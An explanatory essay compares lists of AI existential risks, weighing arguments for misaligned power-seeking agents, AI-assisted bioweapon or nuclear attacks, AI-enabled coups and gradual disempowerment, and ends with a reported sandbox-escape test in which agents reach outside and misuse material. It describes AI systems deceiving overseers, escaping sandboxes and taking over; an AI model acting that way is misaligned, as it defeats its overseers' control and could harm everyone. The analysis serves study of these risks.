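# Which AI Threats Are Rated as Existential Risks, and How the Lists Compare

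## What a threat list rates, and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently strip humanity of power over its own future. Researchers, forecasters, governments, AI companies and commentators have all published lists of the ways this might happen. Most draw on the same threats: an AI system escapes human control, terrorists use AI to make a pathogen, a small group uses AI to gain lasting power, or people hand over so much to AI that they cannot take it back. The top entry varies by list and may be AI systems escaping control, weapons and cyberattacks, or false information.

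Some of this disagreement is real, but much of it comes from people answering different questions. Two people who agree about the risks can give different answers if one names the AI harm that seems most worrying over the next five years and the other names the most likely cause of human extinction. It therefore helps to know how large a disaster a list covers, what kind of thing it ranks, and what quality the ranking measures.

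### Catastrophe and extinction

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he applies the term to any risk that could end Earth's intelligent life too early, or could permanently and drastically ruin its chances of developing well. Extinction is only one such outcome. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that extinction alone would not work as a definition, because humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out early.

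*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilization from which the survivors can never rebuild, and permanent disempowerment. In the third, people may stay numerous and even prosperous but have lost any real influence over where civilization goes. In debates about AI, "existential risk" usually means a risk of extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

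A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of that. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that global catastrophic risk has no single crisp definition, and sources differ on how large the harm must be. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set the line at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests several million deaths, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes harm that affects about a tenth of the world's people but allows recovery. Ezra Karger, who worked on a large forecasting tournament, gives a stricter test in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts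 think about existential risks*. He says at least a tenth of humanity must die within five years, which is about 800 million people, or 800 times the death threshold Saeri and colleagues use.

Two past pandemics show how far apart these lines are. COVID-19 killed millions of people, so an AI-assisted pandemic of the same size would pass the million-death line but fall far short of killing a tenth of humanity. The Black Death came close to that higher line. In another interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts its toll at between 5 and 14 percent of the world's population. Humanity recovered, so the Black Death was not an existential catastrophe. Anything that kills a tenth of humanity also kills more than a million people, so a study that uses the lower line should report higher probabilities even if its experts expect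 the same future as those in other studies.

Showing that a threat could cause mass death isn't enough to show that it could cause extinction. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, and some could adapt after institutions fell. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that a process able to wreck global institutions would still need another mechanism to reach all the survivors.

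There is also a moral reason to keep the two apart. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit saw a much bigger difference between the two wars than between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys the whole human future. Most people see it the other way round. Bostrom estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length are still to come. The comparison assumes that a future life counts as much as a present one, and readers who reject this will see a smaller gap between the two wars.

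### Threats, drivers and outcomes

Many lists mix threats, drivers and outcomes. A threat is a way harm comes about. A driver is a condition that makes several threats more likely but is not itself the harm, and an outcome is the state the world ends up in.

Suppose two companies are racing to sell the most capable AI system. One cuts its safety tests short and releases its system early. The system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its designers or users did not intend, but the shortened tests do not detect this. Customers give the system more and more to do. By the time anyone notices the problem, people can no longer correct, stop or direct the system, which is what "loss of control" means. If they never regain control, humanity is permanently disempowered. People may also die out if the system uses up or destroys what they need to live.

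In this story, the race is the driver, and it causes harm by leading to hasty release. The threat is a misaligned system escaping control, and the outcome is disempowerment or extinction. This kind of driver is called competitive dynamics, meaning pressure on companies or states to release AI faster than they can make it safe. Governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that are too weak or too slow to manage the risks, may also be a driver here. A law that required thorough testing might have prevented the hasty release.

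Every link in the chain needs its own evidence, because one can hold without the next. Companies could race and still release a system that is not misaligned, and people might be able to switch off a system that is.

The distinction between threats and drivers is several years old. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort risks into two tiers. Tier 1 covers deployments of misaligned AI systems too powerful to stop, which are one causal step from an outcome humanity cannot survive. Tier 2 covers "hazardous social conditions", such as unsafe development races, that make Tier 1 events more likely. Ord similarly distinguishes an existential risk from a "risk factor", and in the 80,000 Hours interview gives the example of war between great powers. Ord guesses that removing all chance of such a war would cut total existential risk over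 the coming century by about a tenth. Ord puts that total at one in six, so the reduction would be about one in 60.

Contributions of this kind overlap, so they need not add up to the total. In the story of the two companies, either ending the race or solving misalignment might have prevented the disaster, so the same disaster could count in full toward both. When a list contains both drivers and threats, ranking a driver above a threat therefore does not make the threat less dangerous.

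### Four groups, and two threats that fit them badly

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), by researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, contains the best-known short scheme, which divides the sources of risk into four groups by kind of cause. The last column below applies the distinction between threats and drivers to these groups.

| Group | Kind of cause | What it includes | Threat or driver? |
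|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | AI-assisted bioterrorism, deliberate release of dangerous AI agents, propaganda, surveillance | Threat |
| AI race | Structural | Arms races, automated warfare, profit put before safety, dependence on AI | Mostly driver |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Weak safety culture, leaks and thefts of AI systems, suppressed warnings | Mostly driver |
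| Rogue AIs | Internal to the AI | Flawed goals pursued to extremes, drifting goals, power-seeking, deception | Threat |

Malicious use, which most other authors call misuse, means deliberately using AI to cause harm. The rogue AI group covers misalignment and the loss of control that may follow from it.

The other two groups mainly make these threats more likely. A laboratory with a poor safety culture might let a dangerous system leak to terrorists, or might fail to notice that its own system is deceiving it. But the AI race group also includes a threat in its own right, automated warfare, in which accidents could escalate into mass killing before people had time to step in.

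Power concentration, in which a small group gains lasting dominance through its control of AI, is hard to classify in this scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues place it under malicious use, as "top-down" misuse by governments or corporations. That category fits a deliberate seizure of power better than it fits a path they also describe, in which governments worried about terrorism expand surveillance and keep AI in the hands of a trusted few, and the arrangement becomes a regime that nobody can remove. The people who began it may have meant no harm. A study that counts only deaths would also miss such a regime if it killed no one.

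Gradual disempowerment fits even less well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term for people losing influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. This can happen without malicious actors, accidents or power-seeking AI. Parts of the process appear in the AI race group, under automation and dependence on AI, but its endpoint is not a by-product of some other disaster. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, treats them as a new class, separate from the older accounts of sudden takeover. Critch and Krueger had earlier put the economic displacement of humans in Tier 2, among the conditions that lead to something worse, so the same process can appear as a driver on one list and a threat on another.

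### Five things a list may be rating

Two lists of the same threats can rank them differently because they measure different qualities. The five common ones are probability, severity, concern, importance for action, and most likely cause if a disaster happens.

Probability is the chance that a stated event happens by a stated date, and the number means little without both. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and forecasters, asks separately about events of different sizes. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes one question about AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity and another about a smaller AI disaster.

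Severity is how bad the harm would be. In principle it is separate from probability, but ratings often mix the two. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), and ranked risks by the average. A risk that is certain to do level-3 harm and a risk with an even chance of level 1 or level 5 both average 3, but only the second could cause a catastrophe.

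"Concern" is a vaguer term. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, asked how much concern various scenarios deserved. The spread of false information drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 86% of respondents, compared with 73% for AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. These figures don't rank the scenarios by their danger to human survival. According to the survey's discussion, a scenario may worry people because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the answers cannot show which.

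Saeri and colleagues measured both severity and concern for 24 risks, and the rankings differ. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when experts picked their three top concerns. This may be partly because experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, while everyone chose top concerns from the full list.

How important it is to act on a threat depends on what people can do about it. Ord starts from how much risk a problem contributes, how tractable it is, and how neglected it is. A grave threat that thousands of people already work on may rank below a smaller one that almost nobody studies. The researchers surveyed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* made a similar distinction about the problem of getting AI to do what people want. A majority called it important and harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally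 think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

A judgment about the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe is conditional, because it assumes the catastrophe happens. Suppose one forecaster gives existential catastrophe from AI a 2% chance and attributes 80% of that to loss of control, while another gives it a 20% chance and attributes 40% to loss of control. The first forecaster attributes twice the share of the risk to loss of control, but gives a catastrophe from that cause only a 1.6% chance, compared with 8% for the second.

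Forced choices exaggerate the effect. If everyone in a group thought the cause was 60% likely to be loss of control and 40% likely to be misuse, all of them would name loss of control and misuse would score zero. Kauk (2026) used a forced choice in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asking 241 AI models to pick one of the four groups as the primary cause. The models almost never chose malicious use, but weapons and cyberattacks were the most common top concern among the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues. Even setting aside that one study asked AI models and the other asked people, the results are compatible, because humanity could recover from an attack that killed many people.

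### Who answers, and how to read the average

Risk estimates also depend on how people are asked for them. In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. Forecasting tournaments often include superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts, though that record doesn't guarantee accuracy about events decades away. Any method can suffer from framing effects, in which the way a question is presented changes the answers. For instance, people who see examples of the odds of rare events tend to give much lower estimates of existential risk.

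Finally, a group's answers have to be combined into one number, usually a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean is their sum divided by how many there are. Suppose five people put the risk of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 7% and 10%. The median and the mean are both 5%. If the highest answer is 90% instead of 10%, the median is still 5%, but the mean rises to 21%.

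In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability, with no deadline, that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so headlines of "5%" and "16%" can describe the same answers. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The median better represents a typical respondent's view, while the mean also reflects how high the highest estimates are.

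## How each threat could lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment

To explain how AI could lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment, we need an argument, usually a chain of premises that starts from today's AI. A survey figure such as 5% doesn't include that explanation. Listing the premises makes the weak ones easier to find. It also shows when two scenarios depend on the same assumption, in which case doubting that assumption weakens the case for both.

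### Misaligned agents that gain power

The best-known path to extinction or permanent disempowerment involves AI systems that seek power for themselves. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

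The worry starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Suppose an AI system's goal is to raise a company's sales. Money, computers and influence would all help, and so would staying switched on. If the goal is slightly wrong, anyone who tries to correct it is an obstacle to achieving it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear meltdown, where radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist being cleaned up.

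Carlsmith gives a probability for each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six hold by 2070.

| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
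| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but didn't publish new figures for the individual premises. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, though he later thought 4% was more accurate.

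The closeness of these estimates justifies little confidence. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. The numbers also predate AI's rapid progress since 2021. A reader who now treats the first two premises as certain and leaves the other four unchanged gets 9.9%.

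Multiplying the probabilities of many premises may also bias the answer downward, because people hesitate to call any single claim nearly certain. As a check, Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This check is weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer chain.

Two premises get only 40% each: that power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly everyone, and that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. The second is probably weaker, because many of the standard examples come from very simple systems. In one, developers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests.

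The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such examples fall well short of what the argument requires. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even an agent that does pursue power may want only a little. The argument needs agents that would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to reach their goals.

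Small errors in an AI system's goals would not produce such an agent. A system that valued green tea slightly too much, for example, would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. Thorstad also doubts that advanced AI would misread its instructions as badly as older thought experiments suggest. In one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI system told to quickly cure cancer gives everyone tumors so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it refused and gave the obvious moral reasons.

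One good reply is that a system can understand morality without being motivated by it. Carlsmith gives the example of a system built to lose at chess, which will not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, even once it has learned what people mean by "good". Another is that training may teach the wrong lesson. If developers penalize a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. A polite answer in a chat is therefore weak evidence about what a system would do with real power.

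The other reply is that AI could disempower humanity without any single system seeking world domination. Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns the total effect of many systems, each of which may take only some power. Similarly, chimpanzees have no say in how humans run the world, even though no one person or government rules it.

Thorstad's objection succeeds against anyone who treats instrumental convergence as proof that AI will try to take over. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who thinks the premise about difficulty is more likely false than true. How much the objection should lower the estimate depends on whether training gives AI systems real scruples, and experiments are better evidence about that than thought experiments.

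### Misuse for a biological, nuclear or cyber attack

People could also use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose. The argument that this could end humanity runs as follows:

1. Some weapons could kill everyone, or nearly everyone, if somebody developed and used them.
2. AI makes such weapons faster to develop and available to more people.
3. Somebody who wants to kill on that scale obtains one and uses it.
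4. The attack also reaches isolated survivors, or leaves them unable to sustain themselves.

The first two premises come from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), a collection by Katja Grace and Nathan Young. Their version goes directly from dangerous technology to existential risk. They note that developing a terrible weapon does not make its use highly likely, and the other two premises fill that gap in the argument.

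The fourth is the weakest, because killing most people is not enough. The review *Extinction of the human species* points out that the survivors might also learn about the threat and respond to it. In 2025 a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, examined whether AI could cause extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

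They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads. Launching them all would be cataclysmic, but people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to hit everyone. The fires would make less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

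Pathogens were a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would have to reach them in some other way. The team could not determine whether pathogens were likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out.

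The study found that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, reports that the team considered this a true extinction threat, though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

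In all of these scenarios, an AI system acting on its own would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after nobody was left to maintain it. The last requirement is hard to meet while AI depends on power stations and data centers that people run. Human attackers would have a similar problem, since they would have to keep hunting survivors while the society that supplied them collapsed.

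The RAND team partly answers its own objection about survivors. An attacker could combine methods, for instance by releasing a pathogen and then firing nuclear weapons at the places that escaped it, so no single method would have to kill everyone. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Both points make extinction somewhat easier to cause, but it would still take deliberate effort and great competence.

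The Existential Risk Observatory makes a different criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objects that an AI system could take control without killing most people, then cause extinction without needing to hurry. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of the Netherlands, a country of 9 million. The comparison is a little unfair because a German army had already invaded, but the general point that conquest is much easier than extermination is sound.

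One commenter on the piece partly defended RAND, saying that the study was deliberately about methods of extinction and that critics should name a method it missed. The piece's criticism shows that RAND's findings can't rule out an AI takeover. It gives much less support to the idea that human terrorists could end humanity, because releasing a pathogen would not give terrorists control over the survivors.

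In these arguments, cyberattacks are mostly a step toward something else, such as nuclear war. The Sociable lists three ways the RAND team says AI could lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, disinformation could persuade leaders to launch, or an AI system could break into the systems that control the weapons. In all three cases, the nuclear weapons would cause the deaths. A cyberattack could also shut down power grids, which might kill a great many people, but premise 4 would still have to hold.

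### Seizure of power by a small group

Carlsmith's estimate excludes disasters in which AI gives power to the wrong people. *AI-enabled coups* (2025) deals with one of these, the possibility that a small group could use AI to seize power. The argument depends on a check on rulers that people rarely think about, which is that they need help:

1. Until now, anyone who seized or kept power needed many other people, such as soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse to cooperate.
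2. AI becomes able to do enough of their work to replace them.
3. A small group, perhaps the leaders of a government or an AI company, controls the necessary systems, which obey it even when its orders are illegal.
4. The group tries to seize power and succeeds.
5. Nobody inside or outside the country can ever remove it or its successors, and its power extends far enough to decide humanity's future.
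6. The future it chooses is drastically worse than the one people would otherwise have had.

The fifth premise is the weakest. A coup in one country is not an existential catastrophe, even if it is a disaster for the people there. Other states may resist, and so far dictatorships and empires have ended. Grace and Young make a related point about differences in power between countries, noting that most colonized countries eventually became independent.

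But those regimes depended on people. Soldiers changed sides, officials stopped obeying, and rulers grew old and died. An automated army would not necessarily defect, disobey or age, and automated surveillance could find opponents before they organized. This is a serious reason to think an AI-backed regime might last longer than earlier ones, but a weaker reason to think it would last forever. To last forever, the regime would need its AI systems to remain obedient, its foreign rivals to stay weak, and its leaders to avoid fighting over the succession.

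The last premise is also open to dispute. Grace and Young suggest that people's values might be fairly similar, especially after long reflection, so the new rulers might choose a future that most others could accept. They add that the same worry applies to anything that gives people more power. But AI differs from most other technologies if it also removes the need for other people's cooperation. And people willing to carry out a coup may have different values from most of humanity.

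### Gradual disempowerment and gradual collapse

People might lose their power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could follow from current trends and incentives, without a sudden leap in what AI can do. Their case rests on roughly these premises:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most work, including work in government and culture.
2. Competition pushes companies and states to use the substitute.
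3. Institutions that no longer depend on people's work or support stop serving their interests.
4. People fail to reverse the process while they still have enough influence to do so.
5. The loss is severe and permanent.

The third premise is the least familiar. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens educated and employed, and one that relies on conscripts is limited in what it can order them to do. If AI does the work and the fighting, both the reason and the limit disappear, without anyone becoming more malicious. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces the economic part of this process to the point where people have lost their jobs and can't afford what they need to survive. Because no single AI system or developer is responsible, the paper places much of the remedy in how society adopts AI and provides for people's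 needs.

The premise that people fail to reverse the process is the weakest, because the losses would give them strong reasons to act. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose power. AI development needs investors, customers, electricity and political permission. Mass unemployment might reduce spending and bring to power governments that restrict AI. Grace and Young also object that people have long used software that far outperforms them at particular tasks, without usually losing power as a result. If AI systems have to compete for users, people could drop the untrustworthy ones.

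Defenders of the argument can reply that each step may be reasonable given what everyone else is doing, as when a company replaces some of its staff or a ministry lets AI draft its rules. A country that holds back may fall behind, which is one reason Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination as well as regulation. By the time the harm is obvious, voters may have lost the leverage that strikes, taxes and military service once gave them over governments. This reply is fairly convincing about how the process could begin, but it doesn't show that people could never recover their influence. To show that, the argument probably has to assume that the police and armed forces no longer depend on people either, as the argument about coups does.

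*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow process with a different end, which it calls an accumulative catastrophe. Many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper contrasts this with a decisive catastrophe, which is an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI system (one far more capable than people).

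Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-made fakes have spoiled public debate, and governments and criminals exploit the widespread connected devices. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. None of these problems would end civilization on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Because people no longer trust what they hear and governments are busy at home, nobody organizes a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

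In the future Kasirzadeh describes, the economy and the state stop working, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that both may work very well, but not for people. The two futures partly exclude each other, since a collapse that destroyed data centers and power stations would probably stop AI from replacing people.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports the idea that damage can spread quickly, but it is little evidence that the damage would be permanent, because economies recovered. The accumulative argument therefore makes a stronger case that AI could cause a global catastrophe than that it could cause an existential one.

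### Which arguments share premises

Grace and Young's list shows how much these arguments overlap. The last column of the table matches each of their ten arguments to the threats described above.

| Argument | Main claim | Threat it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | People will build highly capable AI agents whose goals conflict with human welfare | Misaligned agents |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so AI with superior abilities will dominate humans | Misaligned agents |
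| Loss of control via inferiority | AI will make better decisions than people, who will hand most decisions over to it | Gradual disempowerment |
| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make meaningful choices | Misaligned agents, gradual disempowerment |
| Human non-alignment | People with much more power may choose outcomes that others find catastrophic | Seizure of power |
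| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up dangerous technologies and spread access to them | Misuse |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand how AI systems work inside, so powerful ones may do great unintended harm | Misaligned agents |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that can leave everyone worse off | Mainly gradual disempowerment |
| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, which generally bring large risks | None in particular |
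| Expert opinion | Typical members of several expert groups give extinction or similar disempowerment a chance of 0.4% to 5% | None in particular |

The arguments about non-aligned agents, a second species and inferiority all assume that AI will become much more capable than people, and that control will pass to whoever is most capable. Grace and Young doubt the second assumption. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, but it isn't clear that elephants dominate beetles. Companies are more capable than any individual, yet people keep them under some control. If these comparisons hold for AI, they weaken all three arguments.

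Another common premise is that a future humans don't control will probably be bad for them. It is explicit in the arguments about inferiority and speed, and it is close to Carlsmith's sixth premise, to which Carlsmith assigns a 95% probability while admitting to not having thought about it much. Some people might welcome a future shaped by AI systems if those systems were conscious and lived good lives. Carlsmith is concerned about AI forcing such a future on humanity, which is different from humans choosing to share power with AI.

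The arguments from catastrophic tools and human non-alignment require only that AI help some people do what they already want. AI need not have goals of its own or outperform people at everything. Someone who thinks AI will always remain a tool can therefore dismiss the argument about misaligned agents and still worry about misuse and coups.

Shared premises also reduce the chance that at least one of several arguments is right. Suppose two arguments each have a 10% chance of being right. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 19%. But suppose both depend on a premise that has a 20% chance of being true, and each independently has a 50% chance of being right if the premise is true. Each argument still has a 10% chance, but the chance that at least one is right falls to 15%. Grace and Young caution that their arguments often concern the same scenario or use the same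 evidence, so a list of ten arguments does not give ten separate reasons to expect a catastrophe.

### Speed, intent, warning signs and permanence

The four threats would probably look quite different to someone living through them.

| Threat | Speed | Does anyone intend the harm? | Warning signs | Would it be permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agents | Sudden or slow | No person does, but an AI system might | Likely early on, then perhaps fewer | Likely, if AI systems can resist correction |
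| Misuse | Usually sudden | Yes | Possible, from failed or smaller attacks | Only if too few people survive to recover |
| Seizure of power | Sudden, after long preparation | The group intends to rule, and may think it is doing good | Possible, but plotters would hide them | Uncertain |
| Gradual disempowerment | Slow | No | Many, but each may look like ordinary progress | Uncertain |

A slow threat gives people time to respond, but only if they recognize it. Carlsmith expects a good number of "warning shots", cases in which weaker AI systems seek power and people catch them. A bad enough case might lead companies to recall products and governments to pass laws and sign treaties. People have held back from risky technologies before. Accidents led some countries to build fewer nuclear power plants, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans.

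Carlsmith gives several reasons not to rely on this. People could notice a problem and still fail to solve it. More capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehavior people would catch, so the warnings might stop while the danger remained. And even if everyone knew the systems were unsafe, someone might deploy them for profit or advantage. Climate change is a discouraging example, because emissions continued even though the greenhouse effect was first calculated in 1896 and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s.

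The RAND team studied scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases, and found that extinction was not plausible in any of them unless someone was deliberately trying to cause it. That finding does not carry over to disempowerment, which could result from ordinary business decisions without anyone intending it. An AI system would not have to hate people to disempower them either. It might do so only because they were in the way of something it was trying to achieve.

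Permanence is the hardest quality to assess. Extinction is permanent, but it is also the most difficult outcome to bring about. A regime or an automated economy could take power away from people with far less killing, but people would still be alive and might take it back. Whether such an outcome is existential depends on how much power AI would give to whoever, or whatever, was in charge. We can't settle that from history, because every ruler so far has needed human help.

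### When reducing one threat raises another

The clearest conflict is between reducing the threat of misaligned AI and reducing the threat of a coup. Research that makes AI more controllable could lower the chance of an AI takeover but raise the chance of a coup. A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials who never refuse an order, and an AI system that follows its operators' instructions perfectly is much more useful in those roles.

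Such research may still be worthwhile. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 10% and the chance of a human one is 3%. If better control cut the first to 4% but raised the second to 6%, the total would still fall from 13% to 10%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why the trade-off matters, and they aren't evidence for or against the research. The effect on risk also depends on whom the system obeys. A system that follows lawful instructions but refuses to help with a coup would reduce both threats, provided nobody could remove that restriction.

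Stopping coups, however, may also help to prevent AI takeovers. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a group attempting a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. The same commenter pointed out that a successful coup would be a sign that alignment was working, at least in the narrow sense that the AI handed power to the person who had asked for it. Successful coups would therefore mostly replace futures in which nobody takes over.

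Access to AI poses a similar problem. Limiting who has the most capable systems makes it harder for terrorists to get them, but it also gives those who have them more power over everyone else. Releasing the systems widely has the opposite effects. Kasirzadeh's two kinds of risk also pull oversight in different directions. Sudden catastrophes call for central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For slow ones, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of separate bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find. Kasirzadeh proposes combining the two, though any central authority would still need limits on its own power.

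Progress against misalignment might also hasten gradual disempowerment. People now have good reason to check an AI system's work and keep some decisions for themselves, because the system may do something they don't want. If AI becomes reliable, that reason weakens, and a company that still pays people to make decisions may lose business to one that doesn't.

Some precautions involve no such trade-off. In Scientific American, Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These steps would make extinction less likely whether the attacker was a terrorist, a government or an AI system.

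## What tests and incidents show about each threat

Experiments can test some of the premises behind these threats, mostly those that come early in the argument. Researchers can give an AI system the chance to break a rule and count how often it does, or give people an AI assistant and measure what they achieve with it. They can't test whether humanity would recover from a disaster. So for every threat, the case that it could lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment relies partly on inference from today's evidence.

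Most of the recent evidence concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and using websites.

### How often agents break rules in tests

Developers often run agents inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a test of what its Claude models do when the sandbox is insecure. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The item outside may be a password or a file, and nobody tells the agent that it may leave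 the sandbox.

The test separates reaching outside the sandbox from "misaligned use", which means using what is outside it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Claude Mythos 5, a model from earlier in 2026, engaged in misaligned use in 25.8% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 12.7%. The newest models tested, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, did so in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, though they still reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32%. In a separate Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

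According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic thinks that training models to respect boundaries may have contributed to the improvement, but says other factors are still unclear. Anthropic also warns against treating the figures as rates of misbehavior in ordinary use, because the scenarios were unusually tempting and the models ran without the safeguards that come with released products.

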